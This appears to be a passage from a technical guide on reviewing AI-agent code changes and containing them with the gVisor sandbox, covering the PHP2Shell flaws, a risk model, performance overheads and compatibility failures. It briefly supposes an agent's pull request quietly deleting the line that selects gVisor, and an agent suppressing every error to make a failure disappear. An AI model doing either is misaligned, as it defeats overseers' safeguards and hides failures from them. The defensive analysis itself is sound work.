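Reviewers mostly work from a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, but sometimes a flaw lies partly outside it. Yang and colleagues give an example from Wasmtime, another kind of sandbox. A change made one part of the program expect a different kind of index, while an existing caller kept supplying the old kind. The caller didn't appear in the diff because nobody had edited it. A careful reviewer can find such a flaw by reading the surrounding code.

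Reviewers can't check library code that is released after their review. Suppose the thumbnail service's list of libraries allows version 4 or later of the image library. The reviewers check version 4.1 in March, and in June the build system fetches 4.2 without any change to the company's own files. The company can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version and a fingerprint of every library. An update then requires a pull request, but its diff may be only two lines long, showing the new version number and fingerprint but not the thousands of lines that changed inside the library.

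Production also brings inputs that nobody tried. The code that allocates memory for a page looks normal in a diff and works until a customer uploads a plan several meters wide. A reviewer can catch this if they think to ask how large a page can be.

The hardest case is a flaw that already exists in software underneath the change but that nobody has recognized.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell.

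The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains two PHP flaws that could let an attacker run their own code on the server under the right conditions. The first involved PHP's cap on the memory that each request may use. If a request hit the cap at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some of its internal data half filled in and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. The second involved errors that left PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request.

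Suppose the company's website runs on PHP inside the Apache web server, and an agent merges a new account page. The reviewers could check every line of that page and correctly find nothing wrong. An attacker without an account could still trigger the memory-cap flaw on that server before any of the website's own code ran.

The flaws were more than ten years old. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists PHP versions 5 to 8 as affected. A PHP developer found the first signs of the memory-cap problem in 2024 while fixing another problem from a security audit. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, the security team couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled repeatedly. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. The company's reviewers had no realistic chance of recognizing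 a weakness whose seriousness PHP's own experts had missed for two years.

Prompt patching didn't fully solve the problem either. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, and operators then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

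gVisor would not have prevented the initial break-in or protected the website's database password, but the attacker would still have had to get past the Sentry to take over the server through a kernel flaw. This protection was available during the four days when there was no fix to install, since gVisor doesn't need to know about a flaw in PHP to contain what an attacker does with it.

There is no measured benefit to report. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no wave of real break-ins. None of these accounts mentions a server that gVisor protected from an attack.

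### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that agents propose 10,000 changes in a year and 100 of them have a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 70 of these and get them fixed before the merge, the other 30 end up running in production.

Suppose also that 3 of those 30 lead to an attack on the host kernel, and that gVisor fails to stop 5% of such attacks. The expected number of host compromises is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. The other 27 flaws expose data, passwords or the service itself, and the kernel barrier makes no difference to them.

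The table uses the same assumptions for each combination of defenses. It also counts an ordinary container as stopping none of the kernel attacks, which somewhat understates the container's protection.

| Defenses | Flawed changes running | Expected host compromises | Flaws the kernel barrier doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| gVisor only | 100 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Review only | 30 | 3 | 27 |
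| Review and gVisor | 30 | 0.15 | 27 |

None of these inputs was measured. The 5% doesn't come from gVisor's record against known vulnerabilities, which counts selected flaws rather than attacks. The share of flaws that lead to kernel attacks, one in ten, is a pure guess and may be too high, judging by the weaknesses that Rabbi and Turzo found. A lower share would make gVisor matter less for these flaws. The calculation also leaves out flaws like PHP2Shell, which aren't in any of the 10,000 changes.

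### When both defenses fail together

Multiplying the rates assumes they are independent, meaning that a flaw that gets past the reviewers is no more likely to get past gVisor than any other flaw. This is fairly reasonable for honest mistakes, because a reviewer being tired has nothing to do with a bug in the Sentry.

This assumption is a bad one for malicious code. An attacker who can hide a back door from reviewers is probably more skilled than average, and may also know of an unpublished flaw in gVisor. If one of the 3 kernel attacks comes from such an attacker and is certain to succeed, the expected number of host compromises rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1.

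A single change can also defeat both defenses. An agent might add a flawed feature to the thumbnail service and, in the same pull request, delete the configuration line that selects gVisor. A reviewer reading 400 lines of new code could easily miss the deletion.

Flaws can also have a common origin. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy unsafe code, so the 3 kernel attacks might all use the same mistake and method. gVisor would then stop either all of them or none. The average loss would still be 0.15 servers, but it would come from a 5% chance of losing three servers at once. If the attacks were unrelated, the company would have about a 14% chance of losing at least one server and would almost never lose all three.

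AI reviewers are not independent of each other either, so a company that adds a second and third should expect them to overlook many of the same flaws. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the four best models each missed about a quarter of the 265 flaws, and 23 flaws escaped all eight models. If the models had missed flaws independently, fewer than one would be expected to escape them all.

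### Does a sandbox justify lighter review?

Suppose the company relies on gVisor and cuts back on review, so that reviewers miss 60% of flawed changes instead of 30%. The expected number of host compromises doubles to 0.3, which is still far below the 3 expected with good review and no sandbox. Someone who worries only about the servers could call this a sensible trade.

But the other flaws in production also double, from 27 to 54. Some let an attacker copy the customer database. For most companies these flaws are the greater danger, so a sandbox is a poor reason to review such code less.

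The argument for lighter review works better for code with access to almost nothing worth stealing, such as the converter in the split version of the thumbnail service. Reviewers could reasonably spend less time on the converter and more on the recorder, which can write to the database. The converter's narrow permissions justify the lighter review, and gVisor helps enforce them.

Reviewers may also relax more than the sandbox justifies. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. We don't know whether a sandbox makes reviewers similarly careless, but a company could check by comparing how many flaws its reviewers catch before and after it introduces one.

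### Does good review make a sandbox unnecessary?

Without gVisor, reviewers in the example would have to catch 98.5% of the flaws that lead to kernel attacks to keep expected host compromises to 0.15. The best AI model that Yang and colleagues tested caught 78.1% of 265 flaws, and all eight models together caught 91.3%. At that combined rate, the example would still have an expected 0.87 host compromises. Human reviewers might catch some of the flaws the models miss, but all 265 had already got past the projects' own review.

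Better models may well close this gap, but even a perfect reviewer can only judge what is known and present at the time of the merge. Such a reviewer would have missed PHP2Shell, as well as a poisoned library version published the following month.

A company could still decide to run some services without gVisor. If a service runs alone on its own server, accepts no input from strangers and holds the only data worth stealing, an attacker gains little by taking over the kernel. That decision depends on how the company has arranged its servers, not on how good its reviewers are.

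### A joint process

The sandbox and pre-merge review fail in different ways, so a company can use each to check the other. The steps below are recommendations. Research supports only parts of them, and no study has tested the whole process.

**The company should review permissions separately from code.** If an agent's pull request changes both the thumbnail service and its permissions, the company should ask for two pull requests. The permissions include the service's network destinations, its database login and the choice to run it in gVisor. Someone responsible for the servers then approves these few lines, and GitHub can require approval from particular people whenever a change touches particular files. This reviewer only needs to ask what hostile code could do with these permissions, so they don't need to understand the image code.

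No study has measured whether this prevents break-ins. The closest evidence is a study of Chromium OS, cited in *SeRe*, which warns that mixing unrelated edits in one change makes security defects harder to spot.

Tests should run under gVisor before the merge, with the same sandbox settings as the live service. This confines any hostile code in the pull request and reveals programs that don't work in gVisor. It can also reveal code that tries to use a permission nobody requested. For example, if a new version of the image library tries to contact an unfamiliar server, the network rules block the connection. The test may then fail, or the blocked attempt may appear in the network log, and the developer has to explain the attempt.

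Passing tests under gVisor doesn't mean that the code is secure, for the same reason as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Tests that attack the program are more informative. To check for path traversal, for example, Sun and colleagues put a marker file outside the permitted folder and sent the program many disguised requests for it. The company could test the thumbnail service the same way and also send it a collection of malformed PDFs. A successful attack is good evidence of a flaw, but these tests can't rule out flaws they don't check for. Malicious code may also run harmlessly until it reaches production.

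Risky changes should get closer review. Kraishan argues that human attention is becoming the scarce resource and calls for research on how to direct it, but tests no method. Claude Code's large pull requests already waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with 1 to 4 hours for other agents.

It makes sense to review a change more closely if it reads files from strangers, handles passwords, adds or updates a library, or is near code that has had security flaws before. The findings of Sun and colleagues support the last criterion, and the other three rest on common sense. A correction to the wording of an error message probably needs only AI review and tests.

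Using several different AI models on the risky changes is better supported by evidence. Eight models together found 35 more of the 265 flaws than the best one alone. Someone has to read the extra comments, which is another reason not to do this for every change. When two models report different problems in the same file, a person should read the whole file, because both reports may be signs of a flaw that neither one identifies.

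If a company routes changes by which agent wrote them, its own recent record would be a better guide than published revert rates. Kraishan found that developers reverted 6.1% of merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. But developers chose which agent got which task, and the products have changed a great deal since.

When gVisor's monitoring detects that the thumbnail service has started an unexpected program, the security team should trace the container image back to the changes that went into it and tell the people who reviewed those changes what they missed. The reviewers can then write a test that repeats the attack, fix the flaw, and search the rest of the company's code for the same mistake.

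The search matters more with agents than it used to, because they may imitate any copy that remains. Fixing the copies also gives agents safe code to work from. In the web application tasks, agents that worked next to safe code produced secure programs 4.4 percentage points more often than agents with no surrounding code. Nobody appears to have measured whether sending alerts back to reviewers helps them miss fewer flaws later.

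Some alerts won't trace back to a faulty change. After an attack through PHP2Shell, for example, the reviewers of the account page would have nothing to correct, so the alert should go to whoever keeps the company's PHP installation up to date.

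## What the sandbox costs in speed and memory

gVisor adds delay and uses extra processor time and memory. These overheads vary by program. In published tests, some programs run as fast in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and others take more than ten times as long.

Two sets of tests compare gVisor on Systrap, its current default platform, with an ordinary container. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) used a physical server with eight cores. They work for Edera, which makes a competing sandbox, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat their speed figures as authoritative. *A Tour of the gVisor Front* is an undated personal blog post by someone with no product to sell, but it doesn't give hardware or software versions. The table shows how many times as long each task took in gVisor.

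| Task | Moore and Zenla | *A Tour of the gVisor Front* |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prime numbers | 1.00 | |
| Compute a checksum of 256 MB | | 1.41 |
| Compile the Linux kernel | 1.7 to 2.6 | |
| Serve web pages with nginx | about 15 | 5.79 |
| Exchange tiny messages with Redis, using the host's network code | | 10.61 |
| The same, using netstack | | 12.40 |
| Start a container | 1.2 | 4.07 |

(The range for compiling is there because Moore and Zenla give only Edera's lead over gVisor, "59% faster", which can mean two things. The figures for nginx, a web server, and the checksum are ratios of speeds or times under heavy load, not what a visitor to a quiet website would notice.)

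### Why pure computation is almost free

gVisor doesn't translate or imitate a program's instructions. While the thumbnail service works out the color of each pixel, the processor runs the image library's code directly, just as it would without a sandbox. The Sentry gets involved only when the service makes a system call or touches memory that isn't ready yet.

The search for primes is almost pure computation. Four threads completed 366.89 rounds per second in gVisor and 367.84 in Docker, a difference of 0.3%. By contrast, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, does very little work on each message. It spends most of its time receiving requests and sending answers, and both go through the kernel.

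### A simple model

A rough estimate needs only two numbers:

added time per second = calls per second × added time per call

Suppose gVisor adds 1 microsecond to each system call. A program that makes 2,000 calls in one second of work would then take 2 milliseconds (0.2%) longer, while one that makes 200,000 calls in that second would take 0.2 seconds (20%) longer.

Suppose the thumbnail service uses half a second of processor time and makes 1,000 system calls to draw one thumbnail. If the sandbox adds one microsecond to each call, the customer waits 501 milliseconds instead of 500, which is too small a difference to notice.

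The 1 microsecond is an assumption, but it is about right for intercepting a system call and passing it to the Sentry. Tan and He timed getpid, which requests a process number, on an older Intel server. The kernel does almost no work for this call, so nearly all the time is spent reaching it and returning.

| Set-up | Time per call, in nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Linux | 62 |
| Linux with a protection against the Meltdown processor flaw | 236 |
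| gVisor on KVM | 830 |
| gVisor on ptrace | 6,249 |

gVisor on KVM therefore added about 0.8 microseconds, or 0.6 if the server already needed the Meltdown protection. Systrap did not exist in 2021, when Tan and He published these figures. Bogomolov ran the same test on a rented virtual machine in 2023 and found Systrap faster than ptrace, and faster still with the shortcut that replaces system call instructions with a jump.

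The model can be checked against Ant Group's production servers, where most applications made fewer than 200,000 calls per second. Tan and He found that switching between the application and the Sentry accounted for 2% to 3% of their processor samples. At 0.77 microseconds each, 200,000 calls per second would take 15% of one processor core. The two figures are consistent if the applications made far fewer calls than that or spread their work over several cores, and Tan and He mention containers with 4, 8 and 16 cores.

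### Calls that cost far more

The model's main weakness is that it applies the same overhead to every call. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues wrote three versions of a system call that returns the time. The Sentry handled the first by itself, made a host call for the second and went through the Gofer for the third. On KVM, the three versions took 0.63, 5.96 and 45.5 microseconds, compared with 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container.

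These numbers are out of date, because gVisor has changed a great deal since 2019 and neither platform in the study is today's default. But the Sentry still takes longer to respond when it has to call the host than when it can answer from its own memory, and messaging another process still adds more time.

Waiting can also add a lot of time, because the Sentry needs extra host calls to put its threads to sleep and wake them. The Redis test consists almost entirely of such waits. If the test made 200,000 calls per second in an ordinary container, a slowdown of 10.61 times means that each call took about 48 microseconds longer. With the model's figure of 1 extra microsecond per call, the increase would have been 20%, but the measured increase was 961%. For programs that exchange many small messages, it is therefore better to measure the slowdown than to calculate it.

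The checksum result doesn't fit the estimate well either. The program made about 8,000 reads, which should add 8 milliseconds, or 1 microsecond per read. The measured slowdown was 41%, which is about 200 milliseconds, or 25 microseconds per read, if the job normally takes half a second. The post attributes the slowdown to the reads, and copying the data may well account for part of it. The test may also have included the container's start time.

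Tan and He warn that small delays can also add up when a request passes through a long chain of services or queries a database many times. If each of 20 services in a chain adds 1 millisecond, the customer waits 20 milliseconds longer, even though no single team sees a problem on its own servers.

### File access

Young and colleagues measured the largest slowdown in opening and closing a file. This took 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container and 518 microseconds in gVisor when the file was outside the sandbox, 216 times as long. When the file was in a file system that the Sentry kept in its own memory, gVisor took 28.4 microseconds.

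The study predates directfs, so its figure of 216 doesn't apply to gVisor's default set-up today. A company that turns it off for security loses the speed gain from directfs, but gVisor has also replaced the slow protocol that the Sentry and the Gofer used in 2019.

Even at the old figure, the overhead for the thumbnail service would be about 5 milliseconds on a 500-millisecond job, if the service opens and closes ten files per document. This is a good reason to think the safer setting would be fast enough for this service.

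In the 2019 tests, gVisor was much slower at small reads of outside files but nearly caught up when a program read about a megabyte at a time. A service that loads each PDF all at once will therefore do better than one that reads it a few kilobytes at a time.

gVisor can slow down programs that open thousands of files. Google Cloud's examples are programs in languages such as Python and Node.js that import many modules, and builds that compile software from source. Young and colleagues found that importing popular Python modules usually took two to four times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container when the files were outside the sandbox. When the files were in the Sentry's own memory, gVisor was sometimes faster than the ordinary container.

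The company may therefore notice gVisor more when building merged code than when running it in the live service. By Moore and Zenla's figures, a ten-minute compile would take 17 to 26 minutes. Some companies will accept that delay on machines that run strangers' installation scripts. A faster compromise is to use gVisor only for the steps that execute third-party code, but a compiler that reads hostile source files is exposed too. Keeping temporary files in the Sentry's memory should recover some of the lost time but uses more memory.

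### Networking

Netstack is less efficient than Linux's network code, which has been tuned for decades. gVisor's *Performance Guide* calls this an implementation cost, meaning that better code could reduce it. The time it takes to intercept a call is a structural cost, which comes from the design and will never disappear entirely. Netstack also lacks some of the more advanced methods for recovering from network problems, according to the guide.

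In 2019, a one-gigabyte download in gVisor on KVM reached about 34% of normal speed. A one-megabyte download ran at about normal speed, and most PDFs are closer to that size.

The Redis results suggest that switching off netstack to speed up network programs is a bad trade, at least for small messages. The test took 10.61 times as long as in an ordinary container when gVisor used the host's network code, and 12.40 times as long when it used netstack, an increase of 17%. Most of the slowdown therefore remains without netstack, and switching it off exposes more of the host kernel to an attacker.

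Maiti reports that gVisor's network stack adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an AI agent opens a connection. Those agents were calling language models that took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so the delay made no difference. The thumbnail service can avoid most of this delay by keeping one database connection open instead of opening a new one for each document.

### Start-up time

Moore and Zenla measured 684 milliseconds to start a container in gVisor and 572 in Docker, with the container image already on the server. The blog's figures were about 500 and 120. gVisor added less than half a second in both cases, although the ratios differ widely, at about 1.2 and 4.

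The sandbox's startup time is negligible for a service that runs for weeks. It matters for the split version of the thumbnail service, which starts a new converter for each document, because starting the sandbox could take as long as drawing the picture. Kubernetes also has to create a pod for each converter, which takes several seconds according to Ray's documentation.

Ray, a system for spreading Python programs over many machines, has a library that avoids the wait by running gVisor inside pods that are already running. A new sandbox starts in under 100 milliseconds, and one server can hold hundreds of them. The library is an early version that may change or disappear in any release, so building a live service on it now would be risky.

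Kim and Moritz (2026), in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, report starting 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. Moritz, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray*, give the time as 20 seconds. The test used thousands of servers on Google's managed Kubernetes service, and the sandboxes were meant for training AI agents, not for services running merged code.

If "thousands" of servers meant 2,000, the minimum, each would have started 50 sandboxes, or about three per second. In 2019, Young and colleagues created and removed 2.3 gVisor containers per second on a single machine, using Docker. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the similar rates suggest that the record was mainly an achievement in coordinating servers. It is therefore of little use for estimating how quickly a company with ten servers could start a thousand sandboxes.

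Another way to start quickly is to save a running sandbox to disk and restore it later, with the program already loaded. According to gVisor's blog in November 2026, restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from a slow disk now takes 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. If the host already has the saved files in memory, restoring takes 71 milliseconds, down from 651. Modal (2025) found restoring much faster than a fresh start, which makes sense for Python programs that would otherwise import all their modules again.

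The company could save a copy of a converter that has loaded the image library but has not yet seen a document. It would need to make a new copy after every merge or library update, or it would keep restoring the old code and its flaws. It would also have to save the copy before any password or customer data enters memory.

### Memory

Each sandbox's Sentry needs memory for itself and for its records of things such as the program's open files and connections. Young and colleagues cite a design target of 15 MB per sandbox from a 2018 talk by gVisor's developers. At that size, the company's twenty containers would need an extra 300 MB in total. Actual memory use depends on the program, and the target is eight years old.

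The *Performance Guide* measures memory use per container by starting 50 copies of a container, checking how much the server's available memory fell, and dividing by 50. This is more reliable than reading each container's own memory counter, because some container runtimes don't give every container a separate one.

Once memory is set up, programs can use it as fast inside gVisor as outside. Getting new memory is slower because gVisor keeps two sets of mappings, one from the program's memory to the Sentry's and another from the Sentry's to the host's. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that, because of this, gVisor had a lower baseline speed than an ordinary container in a test that repeatedly requested memory.

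The same test shows that gVisor doesn't protect a program from being slowed down by busy neighbors on the same machine. The researchers ran one program for 80 minutes and added a memory-intensive neighbor every ten minutes, up to seven. The program in gVisor slowed down as neighbors were added, because all of them had to wait for the same lock in the host kernel's memory code. This sharing also slowed down ordinary containers.

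Page faults could slow the thumbnail service more than its system calls do. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch, with four bytes per pixel, takes up about 35 MB. If the kernel allocates that memory in 4 KB pieces as the service first uses them, one picture causes about 8,500 page faults. Assuming gVisor adds 2 microseconds to each fault, it would add 17 milliseconds per picture, compared with 1 millisecond for the 1,000 system calls. The real figure may be much lower if gVisor allocates larger pieces at once. The service can also avoid most of the faults by reusing the same memory for the next picture.

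### Old benchmarks and odd ones

The *Performance Guide* is probably the first official source of numbers that people will find. Its explanations are still useful, but most of its graphs show gVisor on the old ptrace platform. The guide warns that ptrace has by far the highest structural overhead and recommends Systrap.

In August 2026, a user asked on gVisor's mailing list about disk results in the Performance Guide that they couldn't reproduce (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). Zach Koopmans, a gVisor maintainer, replied that the guide was about six years old and needed a refresh. That makes it older than both Systrap and directfs, so it probably overstates the overhead of system calls and file access for most users today.

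Junior's own result suggests that new benchmarks can be misleading too. In that test, gVisor read and wrote small pieces of a file five to six times faster than an ordinary container. Koopmans replied that something had to be wrong. gVisor may have been working from memory while the ordinary container used the disk, but the thread doesn't establish the cause.

DigitalOcean moved its hosting platform from ptrace to Systrap and reported more than twice the throughput for a small Node.js application and more than seven times for WordPress, which is written in PHP and opens many files. A company already using Systrap has this improvement, and the figures don't measure how much slower either application still was than in an ordinary container. DigitalOcean also installed a newer version of gVisor at the same time, so the switch to Systrap may not account for the whole improvement.

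### Ant Group's results and the missing Linux patches

The best figures from live services come from Ant Group, where 70% of applications in gVisor had less than 1% overhead by the end of 2021, and another 25% had less than 3%. Tan and He don't give a figure for the remaining 5%. The percentages also cover only applications already moved to gVisor, and Ant Group may not have moved those least suited to it.

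These results took Ant Group a lot of engineering work, so a company that installs gVisor with its default settings shouldn't expect the same numbers. Ant Group's engineers changed how the Sentry handled timers and reduced the number of threads it kept active. By default, gVisor based that number on all the processor cores in the server, even if the container could use only four of them, and wasted time waking and stopping threads. The engineers also modified the host's Linux kernel to see where gVisor was spending its time.

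Perot and Chen admit that, without special changes, gVisor often slows certain programs that read and write a lot of data. Google, Ant Group and Modal have Linux kernel patches that reduce the problem, but other companies do not.

In one of these patches, for KVM, gVisor developer Vagin (2022) proposed a way for the Sentry to request a host call from inside the virtual machine without the slow exit. Google and Ant Group already had private versions of this, and Google's kernel had its own KVM-like system designed for gVisor.

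Linux's maintainers may have declined such patches partly because Google owned gVisor, but KVM's developers also objected to Vagin's proposal because it would have let code inside a virtual machine make arbitrary calls to the host. gVisor's move to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation removes any objection to Google's ownership but not the technical one.

Vagin's change would not help the thumbnail service, because the company uses Systrap on rented servers. The company should run the service on those servers with and without gVisor, using the same documents, and compare the processor time, memory and slowest responses. The load should be realistic, because Perot (2023) noted in *gVisor Systrap platform* that Systrap did best in benchmarks that didn't push it to extremes. If the difference is a few percent, the company can make up for it by renting slightly larger servers. If it is much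 more, the company can start looking for the cause by counting the service's system calls and file operations.

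## Which programs fail or behave differently in the sandbox

Running the thumbnail service with and without gVisor also shows whether it still works in the sandbox. A program in gVisor may run exactly as it would directly on Linux, fail with an error, or keep running but behave differently. The last outcome is the most dangerous because nobody gets an error message.

Most programs run normally. gVisor lists PostgreSQL, MySQL, Redis, nginx and WordPress as "Compatible", but doesn't guarantee that every function works. According to gVisor's *Applications*, the developers also test releases with the regression tests for Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go. A service written in one of these languages will probably work, unless one of its libraries uses an unusual part of Linux.

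### Why gVisor lacks some of Linux's features

gVisor supports only the parts of Linux that its developers have rewritten. gVisor's table for Intel and AMD processors lists 350 system calls, of which 274 work at least partly. On ARM processors, gVisor supports 250 out of 294.

These counts are a poor guide to whether a program will run. At least 14 of the 76 missing calls on Intel and AMD are obsolete or don't work on 64-bit Linux either. Several others restart the machine or load code into the kernel, which the thumbnail service should never do. But the table marks ioctl as fully supported, although gVisor leaves out most of the device-specific requests programs can make through it.

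A program can often work around a missing call. Perot (2024), in *"Qualified" packages/distributions*, gave the example of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It first tried clone3, a newer call for starting processes and threads, and switched to another call when gVisor reported that clone3 didn't exist. This is called a fallback. (gVisor has since added partial support for clone3.)

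Leaving features out also reduces the attack surface. According to gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020), the faulty code in Brewer's example was in PACKET_RX_RING, an optional way to receive packets that gVisor had left out. Implementing every such feature would let more programs run, but it would also give hostile code much more of the Sentry to attack.

### How often programs fail

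*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes the largest published comparison, in which 74,379 programming tasks ran in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%.

These tasks come from datasets for training AI agents, so they aren't merged services, but many consist of running a real project's tests, which is close to what a company does before a merge.

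The final figures slightly overstate gVisor's compatibility because the engineers tested their fixes on the same tasks that had revealed the problems. For a program nobody has tried in gVisor, the original gap of 1.6 percentage points may be a better guide. Gains also cancel losses in the totals. In one dataset, gVisor's pass rate was three points higher than Linux's, probably because some tests pass or fail at random. In another, 2 of 89 tasks that worked on Linux still failed in gVisor.

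Failures were concentrated in a few projects, and a single fix could repair hundreds of tasks. The main risk for a company is therefore that a particular service won't work at all, rather than that every service will fail occasionally.

### Missing and optional features

The table gives the defaults in gVisor's 2026 documentation. The documentation includes warnings about the drawbacks of writing packets and of extra GPU features. The other drawbacks follow from gVisor's design.

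| Feature | Default | How to enable it | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring, a way to queue many reads and writes at once | Off | Operators can turn on a basic version | Programs can reach more of the Sentry's code |
| eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, often for monitoring | Missing | No option | Running the tool on the host gives it access to every service there |
| Device-specific ioctls | Mostly missing | A developer must add support to gVisor | Often exposes the device's driver in the host kernel |
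| Kernel modules, extra code loaded into the kernel | Blocked | No option | A module on the host runs with full kernel privileges |
| Raw sockets, for building packets by hand | Off | `--net-raw` | Programs can reach more of netstack |
| /proc and /sys, files that describe the system | Incomplete | Install a newer gVisor | Small, if the file only holds a fixed value |
| Docker inside the sandbox | Needs extra settings | `--net-raw`, and from Docker 28 also `--allow-packet-socket-write` | Programs can send arbitrary packets |
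| NVIDIA GPUs | Computing and basic management only | `--nvproxy-allowed-driver-capabilities` | Exposes more of NVIDIA's driver |
| systemd, which starts and manages services | Experimental | `--mount-cgroup-v2` | Programs can reach newer, less tested code |

io_uring is rarely a problem, because most language runtimes check whether it works and use ordinary reads and writes if it doesn't. eBPF tools are harder to replace, because a monitor that needs eBPF can't run inside the sandbox, and on the host it can't observe the service's own system calls. Many profilers also fail because gVisor doesn't support the processor's performance counters, though a profiler built into the programming language may still work.

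**Files in /proc and /sys** come from the Sentry, not the host. Some programs read them to decide how to behave. Tan and colleagues found that libraries took unusual code paths when a file was missing, and added several such files to gVisor. Unexpected values can also cause problems. A screenshot in a 2026 post on gVisor's blog shows the kernel version as "4.19.0-gvisor", so a program that requires a newer Linux version might fail to start even if gVisor supports everything it needs.

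**Docker inside gVisor** matters mainly for build jobs that create container images. gVisor supports it, but Docker 29's usual storage method doesn't work on top of a container's normal file system, so the operator has to keep Docker's files in memory or choose an older storage method. Docker 28 and later also need permission to write raw packets. Code with this permission could put a false sender address in a packet, and some networks might accept the packet.

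Docker also needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a privilege that gives nearly full control of the machine on ordinary Linux. In *Giving a sandbox CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, Nguyen (2025) asked gVisor's developers whether granting it would endanger the host. Perot replied that the privilege applies only to gVisor's own kernel.

The privilege still lets a hostile program reach more of the Sentry. Triggering the May 2024 crash flaw, for example, required permission to mount storage, which CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes. A build job that only compiles code should therefore not get the Docker settings.

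**GPU support** covers only computing and basic management by default, which is enough for most AI models. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, programs that draw 3D graphics with Vulkan need the graphics capability, and those that use the GPU's video encoder need the video capability. Operators should enable only the capabilities a program needs.

The media team's video encoder, the one exception in the sample admission rule, may need only the video capability. If so, it would expose more of one driver instead of the whole host kernel.

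**systemd** support is the newest of these features. On September 17, 2026, gVisor announced that systemd could run inside the sandbox, with tests on Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat images. This helps with older services that expect a complete Linux system, but gVisor's compatibility list still marks it "Experimental", so relying on it for an important service is risky.

Anyone using gVisor should test memory limits carefully. According to the gVisor project, programs can create cgroups inside the sandbox, but gVisor doesn't enforce the limits set on those cgroups. If systemd runs two services and limits one to 200 MB, that service may still exceed its limit and use memory the other needs. A limit on the whole sandbox still works.

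### A library update that passes its tests

Suppose an agent updates the thumbnail service's image library from version 4.2 to 4.3. The new version can repair damaged PDFs. Before each repair, it makes a working copy of the file with copy_file_range, a system call that copies data between files without passing it through the program's memory.

The tests include a damaged PDF. They run in an ordinary container, where Linux makes the copy, and they all pass. The reviewers approve the two-line change, and the company deploys the service in gVisor. It works for two days, until a customer uploads the first damaged file and gVisor returns the error "function not implemented".

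Tan and colleagues found the same problem in Syncthing, a program that syncs files between computers. Sixteen of its tests failed in gVisor because this call was missing. The engineers then implemented it, but gVisor's table still lists it as missing. The table may be out of date, or the change may not be in the public version yet, so a company should test the version it runs.

What happens to the customer depends on the library:

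- If it has a fallback, it copies the file with ordinary reads and writes. For a 10 MB file in one-megabyte pieces, this takes about 20 calls. The customer gets the right thumbnail.
- If it stops at the error, the customer gets no thumbnail, and the failure appears in the service's log.
- If it ignores the error, it continues with an empty copy. The customer gets a blank thumbnail, and the service records a success.

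The third case could be much worse than a blank picture. If the library replaces the original PDF with its "repaired" copy, the customer loses the document.

### Finding the cause

The company's engineers should first run the same document through the same container image in an ordinary container, on a test machine. If it fails there too, gVisor probably isn't to blame. They should repeat the test a few times, because some failures depend on timing. Tan and colleagues describe an Android build that often failed in gVisor because one task was deleting a folder while another was writing to it. The build also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls made an existing bug more likely to appear.

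If the document fails only in gVisor, the engineers can turn on a record of the program's system calls. gVisor provides this through the options `--debug`, `--strace` and `--debug-log`, the last of which sets where the logs go. The calls are in the file whose name ends in ".boot". For the damaged PDF, the important line would look roughly like this:

```text
[ 7: 7] thumbnails X copy_file_range(0x5 /tmp/plan.pdf, ...) = 0 (0x0) errno=38 (function not implemented)
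```

Process 7, the thumbnail service, tried to copy plan.pdf and got error 38, Linux's code for a system call that isn't implemented. Programs with a fallback often get this error and carry on, so the engineers should check what the program did next. If it closed the file and reported a failure, the missing call is probably the cause.

They should use sample documents for this, since the log can contain file names and parts of the data that the program reads and writes. Logging also slows the program down.

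### Changing the code, enabling a feature or exempting the service

The company can restore service quickly by going back to version 4.2, unless 4.3 also fixed a security flaw. It then has three ways to use the new version.

Changing the code is the best choice here. An agent can add a fallback in a few lines and offer the change to the library's developers. Reviewers should check that the fallback applies only to errors that mean the call isn't available. An agent told to "make the error go away" might ignore every error, which would hide failures such as a full disk.

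Enabling a feature makes sense if the code is hard to change. gVisor's documentation lists no setting to enable copy_file_range, so the company would have to install a version of gVisor that supports it. If the library had needed io_uring, the company could have turned on gVisor's basic support for it and tested whether that was enough.

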